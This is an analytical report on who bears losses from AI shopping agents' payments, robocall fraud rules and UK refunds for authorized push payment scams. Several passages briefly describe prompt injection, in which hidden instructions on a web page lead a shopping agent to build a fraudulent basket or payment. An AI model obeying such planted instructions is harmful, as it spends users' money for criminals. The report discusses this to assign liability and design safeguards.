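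- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, has the agent present three items to the merchant. One shows that the network has approved the agent, another links the agent to a known customer, and the last seals the payment details.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, uses a token that works only at one merchant and for one total.

If a user signs a mandate for a $60 camera bag and an attacker changes the price to $600 before it reaches the merchant, the signature no longer matches, so the merchant or the network can refuse the payment. Visa's protocol also blocks payments that exceed the user's limits before the issuer approves them, and it creates a record that merchants can use to contest false disputes.

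A valid signature can't prove that the agent understood the request. TinyFish retells a hypothetical from lawyers at the firm Goodwin in which an agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. The traveler has one hour between flights to clear customs and check her bags again, so the ticket is useless even though every record is in order.

To settle such a dispute fairly, a bank would need to know what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and why it chose that flight. TinyFish's *when the first agent purchase gets disputed* points out that the confirmations Visa requires record the transaction but not the reasoning behind it. A provider could store the agent's reasoning and the pages it read. But the provider would then hold a detailed history of each user's shopping, and in a dispute it would supply evidence about its own product.

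The signature doesn't prove that the shop is honest either. A fake shop can offer a real-looking basket, and the user can sign for it. She can also sign for a basket built by an agent that followed hidden instructions on a web page. Signing protects the purchase only from later tampering, so an attack before signing still produces a valid mandate. The deceived user is then worse off than without a mandate, because the merchant can show that she approved the order.

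### When is an agent's payment "unauthorized"?

Visa's rules can't remove rights that federal law gives cardholders. If the law treats a payment as unauthorized, the issuer must apply the legal limits on the cardholder's loss. But the law is unclear about when an agent's payment counts as unauthorized, and the answer depends partly on whether the user pays by debit or credit card.

Regulation E, which covers debit cards, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access to the account. Under the regulation's official commentary, if a cardholder lends her card to a relative or coworker who then spends more than agreed, she is fully liable until she tells her bank that the person may no longer use the account.

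A bank could apply this directly to agents and argue that a user who connected her card bears the loss when the agent spends too much. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. Under current legal thinking, as the firm describes it, that payment may well count as authorized, which would leave the consumer without the dispute rights she has for other electronic payments.

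A consumer's lawyer could answer that the commentary was written about people. A user can judge whether her cousin is reliable, but she can't inspect an agent, and the agent isn't a legal person to whom she could "give" a card. This argument may fail because the provider is a legal person. The lawyer has a better argument when a criminal takes over the agent's account, because the user gave the criminal nothing, and under the commentary a payment is unauthorized if someone obtained access by fraud.

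Prompt injection falls between these cases. The criminal caused the payment, but the agent made it with access that the user had granted. This could be seen as theft through the agent, which would be unauthorized, or as a scam that fooled the user's representative, which probably would not be. The regulation also lets consumers report an "incorrect" transfer, but it is hard to call a payment incorrect when its amount and destination match what the agent specified.

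Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, is less generous in one respect, because it treats use of a card as unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority depends on how things looked to others. An agent with a valid token and a signed mandate looks authorized, so the safeguards that reassure a merchant also weaken the cardholder's claim that the purchase was unauthorized.

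Regulation Z treats a charge for goods that never arrived as a billing error, no matter who placed the order. A credit cardholder can dispute it within 60 days of receiving the statement, so she often doesn't need to claim that the payment was unauthorized. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, whose holders must rely on the network's dispute rules. A user who connects a credit card to her agent therefore has more legal protection than one who connects a debit card, though few users are likely to know this.

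No regulator has settled the matter. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes both regulations, asked for comment on who may obtain a consumer's financial data as her representative, and whether that representative should owe her a fiduciary duty (a duty to put her interests first). FBT Gibbons expects the answer to affect which AI companies can run shopping agents, but not to resolve what happens when an agent stays within its settings and still buys something the user didn't want.

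This gap matters less when wallets require approval for each purchase, since the agent can't complete a purchase the user hasn't seen. It will matter more if providers move to standing limits, as OpenAI expects.

### Payments without chargebacks

Instead of using cards, agents can pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The crypto company Coinbase has built a system called x402 that lets an agent send stablecoins automatically when a website requests payment. The payment settles at once, and neither the user nor her bank has a right to reverse it.

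Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but FBT Gibbons notes that most act only on a request from a court or the police. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 federal law on stablecoins, regulates issuers' reserves and gives holders redemption rights but creates no procedure for disputing a purchase. A fake shop therefore has a reason to ask agents to pay in stablecoins, and perhaps to offer a discount if they do. A provider could remove much of this risk by having its agent pay unfamiliar shops only by card.

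### A $600 camera from a fake shop

Suppose the shop offering the $600 camera is fake. It takes the money, ships nothing and empties its account within a week. The user's agent followed her instructions, and the provider followed all the network's rules.

Under Visa's rules, the user can't plausibly claim that the payment was unauthorized. But because she is treated as if she had bought the camera herself, she also has a buyer's rights, including the right to dispute goods that never arrived. Her bank refunds her and files a chargeback. The shop's bank can't recover the money from the shop, so the shop's bank loses $600 and the agent provider pays nothing.

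The outcome changes if the agent makes a mistake at an honest shop, such as ordering the wrong model. The table compares the likely results in both cases.

| How the agent pays | Fake shop ships nothing | Honest shop ships the wrong model the agent ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, registered agent | Shop's bank | User, unless the shop accepts a return |
| Mastercard, Agent Pay | Probably the shop's bank | Unsettled; probably the user |
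| American Express, registered agent | Probably American Express | American Express, if its protection covers the mistake |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Same as for the card she chose | Probably the user, since she approved the item |
| Card number typed into an unregistered agent | Probably the shop's bank | Probably the user |
| Stablecoin | User | User |

The fake shop could make the dispute harder by mailing her a $4 keyring to get proof of delivery. She would then have to show that she received the wrong item, and a mandate that names the camera would help. She also has to notice the problem in time. A buyer will probably notice that a camera never came, but someone whose agent places forty small orders a month might overlook a missing one.

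In the first column, the card arrangements mostly put the loss on the bank that could have vetted the shop, which is sensible. The agent provider should perhaps bear some of the loss too, because its agent visited the shop's website and could have detected that it was two weeks old. The provider's incentive to build such a check is the risk of losing customers.

The case for not making the provider pay is weakest when instructions hidden in a web page cause the payment. The shop's bank and the user's bank both see an ordinary order. Of the companies involved, only the provider handles both the user's instructions and the page that overrode them, yet none of these arrangements makes it pay by default.

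### Records and controls, but few losses

Networks and providers have reasons for this division. Banks and merchants already know the existing dispute procedures, and a network that invented new ones for a few early users might get them wrong. In Visa's Agentic Ready program, banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants before wider use. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, the Visa executive Rubail Birwadker argues that agents need "continuous validation" because an agent may search, choose and pay over a long period instead of logging in once and checking out. His argument supports controls and records, but it doesn't explain why the cardholder should pay when the controls fail.

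OpenAI's terms rest on the idea that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent. That is fair when a user sets no spending limit and never checks her statement, but less fair when the agent ignores a clear limit that the user set. A provider could also argue that it can't afford to insure $600 purchases while earning nothing from them, though it could charge a fee, as card issuers do.

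Merchants object that they may pay for mistakes they didn't make. In *Agentic Commerce*, Chargebacks911 asks whether they will have to absorb losses on orders they fulfilled correctly, and notes that nobody has clearly defined the AI provider's share. Chargebacks911 sells help with disputes, so it has an interest in raising this concern, but the concern follows from the rules. TinyFish finds no public dispute code for agent purchases at either Visa or Mastercard, so a dispute over an agent's mistake looks like any other. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 online payments a month and has 1,400 fraud reports and disputes. Another 200 disputes over agents' mistakes would raise its rate from 1.4 to 1.6 percent, above Visa's limit of 1.5 percent, even if it had shipped every order correctly.

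Pogorelec (2026) observes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that merchants also have to do most of the technical work. Many have spent years blocking automated checkouts, and OpenAI now asks them to recognize signed requests from its agents and to work with their fraud-screening companies to let those purchases through. Until they do, their systems may decline legitimate agent purchases as suspected fraud. Like Amazon, United Airlines prefers to keep agents out, and it announced in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets.

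Consumers carry the risk of a product they can't inspect, and their bank may not be able to inspect it either. Regulators expect banks to validate the models they rely on, but FBT Gibbons points out that AI companies outside banking generally face no such requirement. The firm advises banks to demand audit rights and indemnities (promises to cover the bank's losses) in their contracts with AI providers. Some providers may therefore bear more of the loss than the public rules suggest, though a promise to the bank doesn't by itself give the consumer a refund.

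Visa's agent rules would support a liability shift like the one for chip cards, because they already require records that would show whether a provider exceeded its instructions. So far, a provider that exceeds its instructions risks being disqualified, but the cardholder remains responsible for the purchase.

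## Robocall rules: identifying callers and tracing calls

American phone companies have to help prevent fraud, but unlike the banks in a card network, they don't have to repay its victims. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, requires them to know their customers, vouch for the numbers that appear on caller ID, help trace suspicious calls and refuse traffic from carriers that break the rules. A carrier that fails to do so can be fined or cut off from other carriers' networks. These duties developed in response to robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Some AI agents now make phone calls, so the rules may already apply to the companies that run them.

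### The path of a call

Suppose a gang wants to phone 50,000 people while posing as a bank's fraud department, with the bank's real number on caller ID. It opens an account with a small internet phone company. This company, called the originating carrier, puts the calls onto the network and passes them to an intermediate carrier, which passes them to the phone companies that serve the victims.

The originating carrier must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a proposal for stricter checks, explains that carriers can currently choose their own methods as long as those methods work. A careless carrier might ask only for a means of payment, where a careful one would ask why a new customer needs to make 50,000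 calls.

The originating carrier then uses a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to the caller's number on each call. The signature carries one of three attestation levels, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes as follows.

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
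| B (partial) | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call arrived from abroad |

The victim's carrier checks the signature and can use the level when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam. The gang's calls should get a B at best, since the number belongs to the bank. Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call that crosses older equipment arrives without one.

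The intermediate carrier may accept the calls only if the originating carrier appears in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register the FCC opened in 2021. Each carrier files details of its business, its progress on call signing and its plan for stopping illegal calls, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). An officer must declare under penalty of perjury that the filing is true. Carriers have had to renew their filings annually since early 2026, and the base penalty for false information is $10,000, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*.

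Besides being listed, every carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the carriers that pass calls directly to it aren't using it to carry a high volume of illegal calls. Acquirers have a similar duty to monitor their merchants, but they also pay for their merchants' fraud.

Carriers must block some illegal calls and may block others. They can identify these calls by numbers that should never be used for outgoing calls, by suspicious calling patterns or by the results of earlier investigations. They must not block a call to 911 unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful.

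If the gang's calls get through and a victim complains, the Industry Traceback Group, a private body under FCC oversight, can trace the calls. It asks the victim's carrier which company delivered the call, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating carrier. Each carrier must reply within 24 hours, so a call that crossed four carriers could take four days to trace. The originating carrier then names its customer. If that carrier accepted a false name when the gang signed up, the trace can go no further.

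### Cutting off a carrier

On November 13, 2026, the FCC removed eight carriers from the database, including Quantum Link VOIP and Scissortail Communications, because they had failed to answer multiple traceback requests. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that other carriers had two days to block all traffic from the eight. The duty is easy to enforce because failing to reply was itself a violation, so the FCC didn't have to show that the eight had known about any fraud. But blocking all of a carrier's calls also cuts off any honest customers it has.

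Other cases have taken much longer. In 2025, investigators traced several calls impersonating Walmart to a carrier named SK Teleco (FCC, 2026). SK Teleco had promised in its database filing to answer traceback requests within 24 hours, but it answered none about these calls. The FCC sent it a formal notice on December 2, 2025, issued an initial decision on April 20, 2026, and on June 12 ordered other carriers to block it. The carriers directly downstream then had up to 30 days to comply, though they could begin within 48 hours.

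The process therefore took more than six months from the first notice. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that downstream carriers knew about SK Teleco from repeated tracebacks but kept accepting its calls. The same 30-day period applied to Belthrough, another carrier that failed to cooperate, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

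The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, but that total is a poor measure of how much fraud the removals stopped. Most of the removals came in August 2025, when the FCC removed over 1,200 carriers that had failed to correct deficient filings. It had warned 2,411 carriers the previous December. Earlier in August it had removed a group of 185, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback. Some of the others may have been defunct companies or small businesses that neglected their paperwork.

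### Lingo Telecom and the fake Biden calls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. Caller ID showed the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with the calls.

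Lingo Telecom, the originating carrier, gave 3,978 of the calls an A-level attestation, telling other carriers that it had verified the caller's link to the number. But it had relied on a general promise from its customer, a company that placed automated calls for others, to use only numbers it was entitled to use. The false attestation made the calls look more trustworthy than an accurate B-level attestation would have.

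The FCC initially proposed to fine Lingo $2 million. In August 2024 they settled for $1 million, or about $250 per call, and the FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo also agreed to obtain the following from its customers:

- the business's legal name and place of formation, with records to confirm both
- recent proof that it was in good standing there
- a federal employer or business registration number, if it had one
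- a physical address and an active phone number, again with records
- the kind of goods or services it offered, and evidence such as a website or storefront
- the name of a person authorized to act for it

These checks would expose a shell company with a mail drop for an address. They probably would not have stopped the Biden calls, because Lingo's customer was a real business that could have supplied all the documents. Lingo needed to check who had the right to use the number. The FCC's May 2026 proposal addresses this failure by making a customer's general promise insufficient for an A-level attestation. The carrier would need to have assigned the number itself or to see a digital certificate from the company that did.

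The case concerned an election, but a gang posing as a bank could exploit the same weakness. Similarly, if an agent provider checked only its users' identities, a user with a genuine passport could still instruct an agent to impersonate someone else.

### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026 the FCC asked whether originating carriers should have to collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued ID number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to state the purpose of their calls and the internet address they would call from. Carriers would verify these details and keep the records for four years after the customer left, to match the time limit for bringing some robocall cases.

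The FCC modeled the idea on banks' KYC rules. It raised most of these measures as questions, but it formally proposed a base penalty of $2,500 per illegal call for carriers that violate their duty to know their customers. At that rate, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have cost it about $9.9 million. The FCC also considered an alternative penalty per customer, which would not increase with the number of illegal calls the customer made.

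The effect of such a large penalty depends on what a carrier must do to avoid it. For a carrier that earns half a cent per call, one penalty would wipe out the revenue from 500,000 calls. If "effective" measures must stop every illegal call, the carrier will refuse any customer it has the slightest doubt about. If the carrier only has to complete certain checks, it can serve everyone who passes them.

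The FCC therefore also asked whether a safe harbor should protect carriers that follow baseline guidance, use an accredited company to verify customers, or run AI or other automated systems that identify bad actors and prevent illegal calls. The first two options would be predictable, but a carrier could follow every step while ignoring obvious fraud. The third would reward results, but someone would have to decide how many scams a system could miss and still count as effective.

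A second proposal, from May 2026, would tighten the duty to watch upstream carriers. Companies would have to collect details of an upstream carrier's owners, finances and past enforcement cases, speak to one of its leaders, and look for warning signs such as a copied website or AI-generated photos of staff. They would then have to monitor its traffic and drop it if they had reasonable grounds to think it was sending illegal calls. The proposal would also remove the current rule's limit to a "high volume" of illegal traffic.

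The FCC argues that it can require more thorough checks on carriers than on ordinary customers because there are far fewer carriers. The database listed 10,872 in April 2026, while American homes and businesses had 471 million phone connections. A carrier that cut off another on objectively reasonable grounds would have a safe harbor, but it would have to explain its decision and normally give five business days' notice. The notice would protect honest carriers from being cut off suddenly by mistake, but dishonest carriers could use the time to make many more calls.

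In October 2025 the FCC proposed that phones indicate A-level attestation only when they also show a verified caller name. In July 2026 it proposed measures to keep dishonest carriers from entering the database or returning after removal.

The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted any of these proposals by the end of November 2026, but it did adopt narrower rules that month on who can obtain phone numbers directly. Internet phone companies will need new certifications focused on national security, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that several Chinese telecom companies will lose direct access to US numbers.

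### Did the system reduce fraud?

Robocall complaints have fallen more than robocalls have. The FTC received over 3.4 million complaints in fiscal year 2021 and about 1.1 million in 2024. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated slightly more than 50 billion robocalls in each of those years, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. Americans were still receiving billions of robocalls a month in November 2026, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

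Several explanations fit these numbers. A smaller share of robocalls may be illegal, phones may silence more of them, or people may have given up on complaining. Some scammers have also moved to text messages. The FCC still receives more complaints about illegal calls than about anything else. Its 2026 proposal puts victims' losses at $850 million a year, but that figure comes from a 2025 document, so it doesn't show whether losses have changed.

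The evidence on call signing is better, and most of it is discouraging. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A attestation. Some of those signatures are false, like Lingo's. Others are probably correct, because a scammer can legally rent a number and call from it. An A attests only to the number, not to the caller's honesty. Signed mandates for agent purchases have the same limit.

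The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half carried an A or B attestation. None deserved an A, but a carrier could correctly give some of them a B, because it can know its customer without knowing whether the number belongs to that customer. The combined figure therefore overstates how many signatures were wrong.

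Transaction Network Services, which analyzes calls for carriers, provides a cleaner test because it looked at calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of these calls, compared with 57 percent for other carriers. The largest companies evidently can sign most calls properly, so the technology is not the main obstacle.

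Incentives are a more likely explanation for false A-level attestations. Numeracle notes that originating carriers earn money from call volume, whether or not the calls are honest. A carrier loses nothing by giving a false A-level attestation unless someone investigates, and the attestation may help its customer's calls get through. Agent providers have the same weak incentive to stop outbound fraud.

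The body that oversees call signing has also done little to punish abuse. It can revoke the credential a carrier needs to sign calls, but as of May 2026, it had told the FCC that it had permanently revoked credentials on its own initiative only when carriers failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It had revoked others after FCC enforcement, and some carriers had corrected their signing practices when it contacted them. The database also has gaps. In July 2026, it held 6,689 filings in which carriers claimed full or partial use of call signing, but only 2,143 carriers were listed as authorized to sign. Some may share credentials, and the FCC asked whether that explained the difference.

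Most illegal calls seem to come through a small number of companies. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it analyzed. This concentration should make enforcement easier, but the people behind a banned carrier can start another one. The Industry Traceback Group has identified groups of carriers that appear to be the same business under different names. A company removed from the database needs the FCC's permission to return, but a new company with a different owner on paper can join without it. The proposed upstream checks would therefore cover owners' identities and similarities to carriers already cut off.

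### What the rules cost lawful callers

A carrier that relies too heavily on attestation levels will block lawful calls. If 100 of 1,000 calls are illegal, and 48 percent of the illegal calls and an assumed 80 percent of the lawful ones carry an A, then blocking everything below an A stops 52 illegal calls and 180 lawful ones. Carriers therefore combine the level with other evidence, such as how many short calls a number makes.

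Other carriers are more likely to block some lawful callers' calls or mark them as spam. Convo, which provides calls through sign-language interpreters, fears this will happen to its deaf users because their calls will get a C. A business can also lawfully display its main number when it calls from a different line, which looks like spoofing to a carrier that hasn't verified the arrangement. Better verification would reduce false positives for these callers if they have an affordable way to obtain it.

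Customer checks would put a different group at risk, because many people buy prepaid phone service without showing documents, and some have no current ID or fixed address. The FCC asked how prepaid service should fit into the new rules and acknowledged that millions of Americans depend on affordable phone service. It also noted that criminals use devices filled with prepaid SIM cards to send fraudulent texts in bulk. If carriers checked all 471 million connections and wrongly rejected one in a thousand, they would cut off 471,000 connections.

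A tiered rule would avoid much of this harm. Someone who makes five calls a day can't run a robocall campaign, so a carrier could sell her a basic plan with few questions and ask for documents only if she wants to make thousands of calls. The FCC is considering such tiers, but it has never defined "high volume". A gang could also split its calls among many small accounts. To catch this, carriers would have to look for accounts used in similar ways, which means monitoring all customers more.

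The proposals also raise privacy concerns. Each carrier would hold ID numbers and supporting documents for years after a customer had left, and thieves could steal them and commit the kind of fraud the rules are meant to prevent. The FCC asked what security measures carriers would need. For now, it rejected a proposal to let carriers rely on checks another company had done, because it feared a loophole. Customers who switch carriers would therefore leave copies of their documents with each one.

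The FCC expects customer checks to add minimal cost because many carriers already do them. That is less convincing for small companies, which make up about 96 percent of the competitive local phone carriers in the FCC's count. A large carrier can spread the cost of an automated identity system over millions of customers, while a rural internet company may need an employee to do the work by hand. WISPA, a trade group for wireless internet providers, asked the FCC to take this into account. A single standard could push some small carriers out of the market even if their customers caused no trouble.

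### Is a calling agent a carrier or a caller?

Less than three weeks after the Biden calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The law bars artificial-voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented, and it places limits on those to home lines. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. They don't have to prove that the caller meant to deceive anyone.

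The ruling also affects honest users. These restrictions generally don't cover an agent that phones a restaurant's landline to book a table, but an agent that calls a plumber's mobile phone for a quote needs the plumber's consent. A plumber who advertises the number has arguably given it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law.

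The law applies to whoever makes the call, which for an AI agent could be the user or the provider. In 2015 the FCC said the caller is the person who physically places the call or is so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as having done so. It decided that the company behind an app was not the sender if the app texted only people the user chose, but was the sender if the app texted the user's whole contact list by itself.

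An agent told to "find me a roofer for under $5,000" chooses whom to call and what to say, so its provider looks like the caller. If the user supplies the list and the script, as an outbound fraudster might, the user looks more like the caller. The provider would then bear the least responsibility in the most dangerous case. The FCC reduced this problem by saying it would also consider whether a platform had knowingly allowed unlawful calls, and a separate FTC rule covers companies that knowingly help telemarketing fraud.

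Whether the provider is also a carrier depends on the definition of "voice service". The service must connect to the public phone network, use ordinary phone numbers and provide voice communications to an end user, directly or indirectly. In July 2026 the FCC said it believed dialing platforms, call centers and cloud services qualify if they meet these conditions, even if they own no network equipment. A calling agent that rents numbers and places calls through another company's network meets the first two conditions.

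The condition about an end user is harder to apply. The provider could be seen as furnishing phone service to its user, who reaches the roofer through the agent. But because the provider's software speaks on the call instead of the user, the provider could equally be seen as the end user, buying phone service from a carrier like any other business. Numeracle raised a similar question in 2023 about software that makes reminder calls for medical offices, and said the answer was unclear. The FCC has since asked whether to revise its definition of "end user" to settle when a company furnishes voice service and when it merely uses it.

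Whether an agent provider counts as a carrier would matter most in a traceback. Suppose the gang posing as a bank uses a calling agent, and investigators trace one of its calls to the originating carrier, whose records list the agent provider as the customer. If the provider counts as a carrier, it must have a filing in the database and identify the user responsible within 24 hours. If it is only a customer, the traceback rules don't require it to answer, although the carrier could threaten to cut it off. Yet the provider would probably have a transcript of every call, which phone companies normally don't have.

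## Sharing scam losses among banks, phone companies and platforms

Tracing a scam call to its source doesn't return the victim's money. Suppose the gang posing as a bank's fraud department calls a retiree in Leeds and says a thief has got into her account. She logs in, passes every security check and transfers £20,000 to an account the caller says is safe. British banks call this authorized push payment (APP) fraud because the account holder authorizes the payment and sends the money herself, unlike a card payment, which the shop pulls from the customer's account.

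A bank transfer has no equivalent of a chargeback. The money goes to a mule, someone whose account the criminals use, and they can move it again within minutes. British firms have recovered only 16 percent of the value of the claims they had to refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. The retiree's bank can also truthfully say that it followed its customer's instructions.

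Criminals have been moving toward this kind of fraud. APP losses in Britain rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorized fraud, mainly on cards, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body (cited in Payment Expert, 2026).

### Britain's refund rule

Before October 2024, a British victim's chance of a refund depended on where she banked. Most large banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members repaid 68 percent of what their customers lost to APP fraud. Firms outside the code repaid 17 percent, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee.

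On October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds of scam losses compulsory for transfers over Faster Payments, which carries most everyday bank transfers. The Bank of England did the same for CHAPS, which carries large same-day payments. Individuals, very small businesses and small charities qualify if they pay from one UK account to another. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. It also excludes transfers within a single bank, a gap that the consumer group Which? (2026) has criticized. Ordinary disputes with a seller, such as over a poor-quality sofa, aren't covered either.

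The retiree's bank normally has five business days to repay her. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to repay more than £85,000 per claim. It then collects half of the refund from the firm that held the mule's account. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) lists this 50:50 split among the scheme's main elements.

A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, as Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) explains. Under the rules, customers should pay attention to warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report. A bank can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if a vulnerability made it much harder for the customer to protect herself.

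The equal split is simple to administer, but it ignores fault. A bank that warned the retiree twice pays the same half as one that didn't warn her at all. The chip rule for cards, by contrast, moved the loss to whichever side had skipped the safeguard. Splitting the loss also weakens each firm's incentive to prevent it. But for the mule's bank, paying half was a big increase, because receiving firms had generally paid nothing before, even though they had opened the accounts that the criminals used.

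### How much victims get back

In the scheme's first 18 months, to March 2026, firms repaid £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in claims that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days. The 88 percent covers only the 301,500 claims that firms treated as reimbursable, out of about 438,300 that consumers made. The regulator relies on data from sending firms and has no information from receiving firms to check it against.

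Frontier Economics used a broader measure that includes many payments outside the scheme, such as transfers to crypto exchanges, and found that the share of losses repaid rose from 54 percent before the rule to 65 percent after it. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives a third figure, 97 percent of in-scope claims. The regulator's 88 percent counts the excess and amounts above the cap as unpaid losses, which may explain part of the difference. The 65 percent figure is the most useful for judging how well people are protected against this kind of scam, because victims can lose money whether or not the scheme covers the payment.

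A victim's choice of bank still matters. Frontier Economics found that individual firms repaid between 21 and 94 percent of APP losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because it thought the customers had been careless, while others never rejected a claim on those grounds.

### Did the rule reduce scams?

Frontier Economics estimates that monthly scam losses over Faster Payments were 21 percent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Losses per £1 million transferred also fell, from £181 to £116, so a drop in the total amount transferred can't explain the change.

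The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent. The five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most, and some made no progress. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period will tend to look better in the next by chance, so this comparison probably overstates the rule's effect. But interviews with the firms also suggest that the rule helped. One firm that hadn't belonged to the voluntary code said the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then bought new detection models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were around 50 percent below its forecast.

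UK Finance (2026) disputes that fraud is falling, objecting that the evaluation dates each scam by when the victim paid, while industry statistics use the date the bank closed the claim. If a man puts £40,000 into a fake investment in June 2024 and discovers the truth in November 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, after the rule began, even though the scam took place before it. Dating scams by payment is therefore the better way to test the rule, but some scams that have happened since it began may not have come to light yet. To make the periods before and after the rule comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, and it draws no conclusion about investment scams.

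The latest industry figures are harder to reconcile with a lasting improvement. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose 22 percent from a year earlier, to £316 million, and cases rose 25 percent, to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69 percent of those cases were purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for something that never arrives. Buyers usually notice fairly soon, so late reporting can't easily explain such a large increase. Some of the growth may be in payments abroad and other transfers that the scheme doesn't cover. The regulator's data, by contrast, show 6 percent fewer reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. In its first year, the rule probably reduced the scams it covers, but it has not stopped APP fraud overall from growing.

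Criminals have good reason to move to payments outside the rule. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts had been fairly stable since 2020, but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. APP losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the regulator finalized the rule.

This displacement could cancel the scheme's net benefit. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud controls, claims handling and compliance. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This excludes refunds, which only move losses from victims to banks. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims have yet to report and subtracts £39 million, assuming the rule caused the whole increase in international scams. The result ranges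 from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible but unproven.

### Did refunds make customers careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care. A person who expects a refund might ignore her bank's warnings, or invent a scam to claim money she never lost. The £100 excess is meant to discourage this, like the excess on a car insurance policy.

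There has been little sign of it so far. Firms rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and the rate in the two most recent quarters was the lowest since the scheme began. They rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value because they established that the customer was lying. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* describes a survey of more than 1,500 UK adults in which people who had received refunds reported feeling more vigilant about fraud.

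This evidence is weaker than it looks. Banks told Frontier Economics that the carelessness exception is hard to use even when they think a customer ignored obvious warnings, so a low rejection rate may partly reflect the difficulty of proving carelessness. A few firms also suspect that false claims have risen but can't prove it. People who have just lost money to a scam may well feel more vigilant whether or not they get a refund.

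Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the refund policy in January 2025, and people can't become careless because of a rule they have never heard of. They could become less careful as awareness spreads, but they would still have reasons to avoid scams even if they expected a refund. In the same survey, 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects from the experience.

### Delayed payments and closed accounts

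For honest customers, the rule mainly means extra questions and held payments. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A man buying a used van from a stranger might miss out on it while his bank investigates. Frontier Economics found that controls had caused more friction, mostly for payments abroad or to crypto exchanges, for suspected money mules, and for customers who might be vulnerable. It found no sign that people were using Faster Payments less.

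Nobody seems to have counted how many honest payments the banks delayed or how many accounts they closed by mistake. Before the rule began, the regulator estimated that friction and delays would cost consumers between £6 million and £25 million a year. Subtracting that from the basic net benefit of £17 million to £29 million gives anything from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million, so the missing counts matter for judging whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

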